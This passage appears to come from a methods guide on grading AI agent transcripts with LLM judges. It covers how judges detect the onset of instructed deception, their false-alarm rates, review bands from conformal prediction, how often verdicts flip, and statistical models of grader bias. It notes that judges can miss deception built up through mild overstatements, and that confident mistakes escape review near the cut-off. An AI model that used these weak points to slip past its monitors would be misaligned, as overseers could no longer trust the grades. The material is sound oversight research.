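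In the full human study, people placed the onset exactly at the known turn in 67% of cases and within one turn in 77%. On the whole collection of more than 36,000 conversations, the judge's figures were 71% and 84%. Both people and the judge knew which instruction the agent had received before they looked for its effect, an advantage that transcript graders usually lack. Agreement on the onset could be much lower when deception builds up through mild overstatements.

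The study also measured false alarms by asking about an instruction that the agent had never received. On clean conversations, people wrongly reported seeing its effect 8% of the time, and the judge did so 2.0% of the time. The judge's rate was 0.6% on the five tasks in the human study and 2.6% on the other 19. Both rates are low, but an evaluator who used the 0.6% rate to correct results on the other 19 tasks would account for less than a quarter of the false alarms there.

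The rubric, prompt, model version, cut-off and aggregation rule all have to be frozen, since a change to any of them makes the test out of date. The choice of panel has to be frozen too. Apollo's best group of three judges had an average error of 0.82 points, compared with about 0.9 for the best single judge. But Apollo picked the group and measured its error on the same transcripts, so it describes the gain as an upper bound.

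### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A grader doesn't have to label every case. It can abstain near the cut-off and leave the decision to a person.

For example, the lenient grader from earlier typically gives 0.65 to a turn that should score 0.75, and it wrongly passes that turn in 69% of single readings. If a reviewer who decides correctly handles every score from 0.55 to 0.85, the rate of wrong passes falls to 16%. The review band reduces errors from bias as well as noise here because the bias is smaller than the band.

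Conformal prediction can set the width of the band from data. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges score summaries from 1 to 5. On half of the data, they measured how far each judge's scores were from the human scores and found a distance *q* that about 90% of the differences fell within. For each new summary, the prediction set contains every score within *q* of the judge's, and on average it includes the human score at least 90% of the time.

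To use this with a cut-off, an evaluator would send a case to a person whenever its set contains scores on both sides of the cut-off. On a scale from 1 to 10 with a cut-off of 7 and a *q* of 1, the judge would decide alone on scores of 5 or below and 8 or above, and a person would decide the cases scored 6 or 7. If *q* is 2, the person would also decide the cases scored 5 or 8.

Gupta and Kumar propose a different use, treating a wide set as a sign that the judge is unsure about a particular text. Across all judges and criteria, set width correlated at 0.58 with the judge's error. Within single criteria the correlation was much lower, at 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and about zero for relevance. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from some criteria being harder than others.

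In their formula, *q* is the same for every text in a test for a given judge and criterion, so the width of the set depends only on the score. If *q* is 2, a score of 3 always gives a set of five values, and a score of 5 always gives a set of three because the scale ends at 5. The sets are a sound way to express how wrong a judge tends to be on a criterion, but this version can't distinguish hard transcripts from easy ones with the same score. The 90% guarantee is also an average over all texts and may not hold for the hard ones.

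Disagreement between a judge's repeated readings may also be a sign of doubt, but Lail and Markham found it weak. The spread of a judge's scores rated 0.60 for spotting wrong decisions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge with a fixed bias can make the same mistake on every reading, so its scores may not vary even when they are wrong.

A reviewer who reads only the cases near the cut-off will never see the confident mistakes, because their scores are far from it. The evaluator should also review a random sample of clear passes and clear failures. If 100 randomly chosen passes contain no bad transcripts, probably fewer than 3% of all passes are bad.

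### Reporting how often verdicts change

The last check is to regrade the same saved transcripts, changing one thing at a time, and publish how many verdicts change in each direction. In this invented example, the original procedure gave 40 of 200 transcripts a failing verdict.

| Change to the procedure | Pass becomes fail | Fail becomes pass |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading by the same judge | 5 | 6 |
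| Turn cut-off of 0.65 instead of 0.70 | 14 | 0 |
| Four flags required instead of three | 0 | 9 |
| Different judge model | 21 | 4 |

The second reading changes 5.5% of all verdicts, but it overturns six of the 40 failures, or 15%. Someone disputing a failure verdict needs the 15% figure. The number of failures barely changes, from 40 to 39, so reporting only the failure rate would hide the instability. The different judge changes verdicts mostly in one direction, which suggests a stricter standard, but we can't tell from the table which judge is right.

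When a result is a difference between two conditions, the evaluator can also count how many labels would have to change to eliminate it. In *Validating the Comparison*, one difference would disappear if seven of 600 labels changed, and two others would take 21 and 50 changes. These counts are not error rates, but rerunning the grader helps interpret them. If 5.5% of labels flip independently at random, about 33 of the 600 would change on a second reading, and the difference could easily move by six or seven labels in either direction. A result that depends on seven labels is therefore fragile, but this kind of noise does not threaten one that depends on 50.

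A statistical model can separate several causes of change. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework based on generalised linear models, which predict a grade from a weighted sum of factors. For transcript labels, such a model might be

log-odds of a flag = baseline + grader + transcript + β × length + δ × (AI grader × length)

If people and an AI judge grade the same transcripts, δ measures whether the gap between their grades grows as transcripts get longer. The statistical model can also estimate whether a judge favours its own model family. AISI uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. For graders or transcripts with few labels, it bases its estimates partly on data from the others.

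The accompanying paper, *Skewed Score* (2025), demonstrates the framework only on simulated data. The simulations show that the method can recover effects its designers put into the data, but they don't show how large those effects are in real graders. The model would also miss a bias that people and AI judges share, because it detects only differences between graders.
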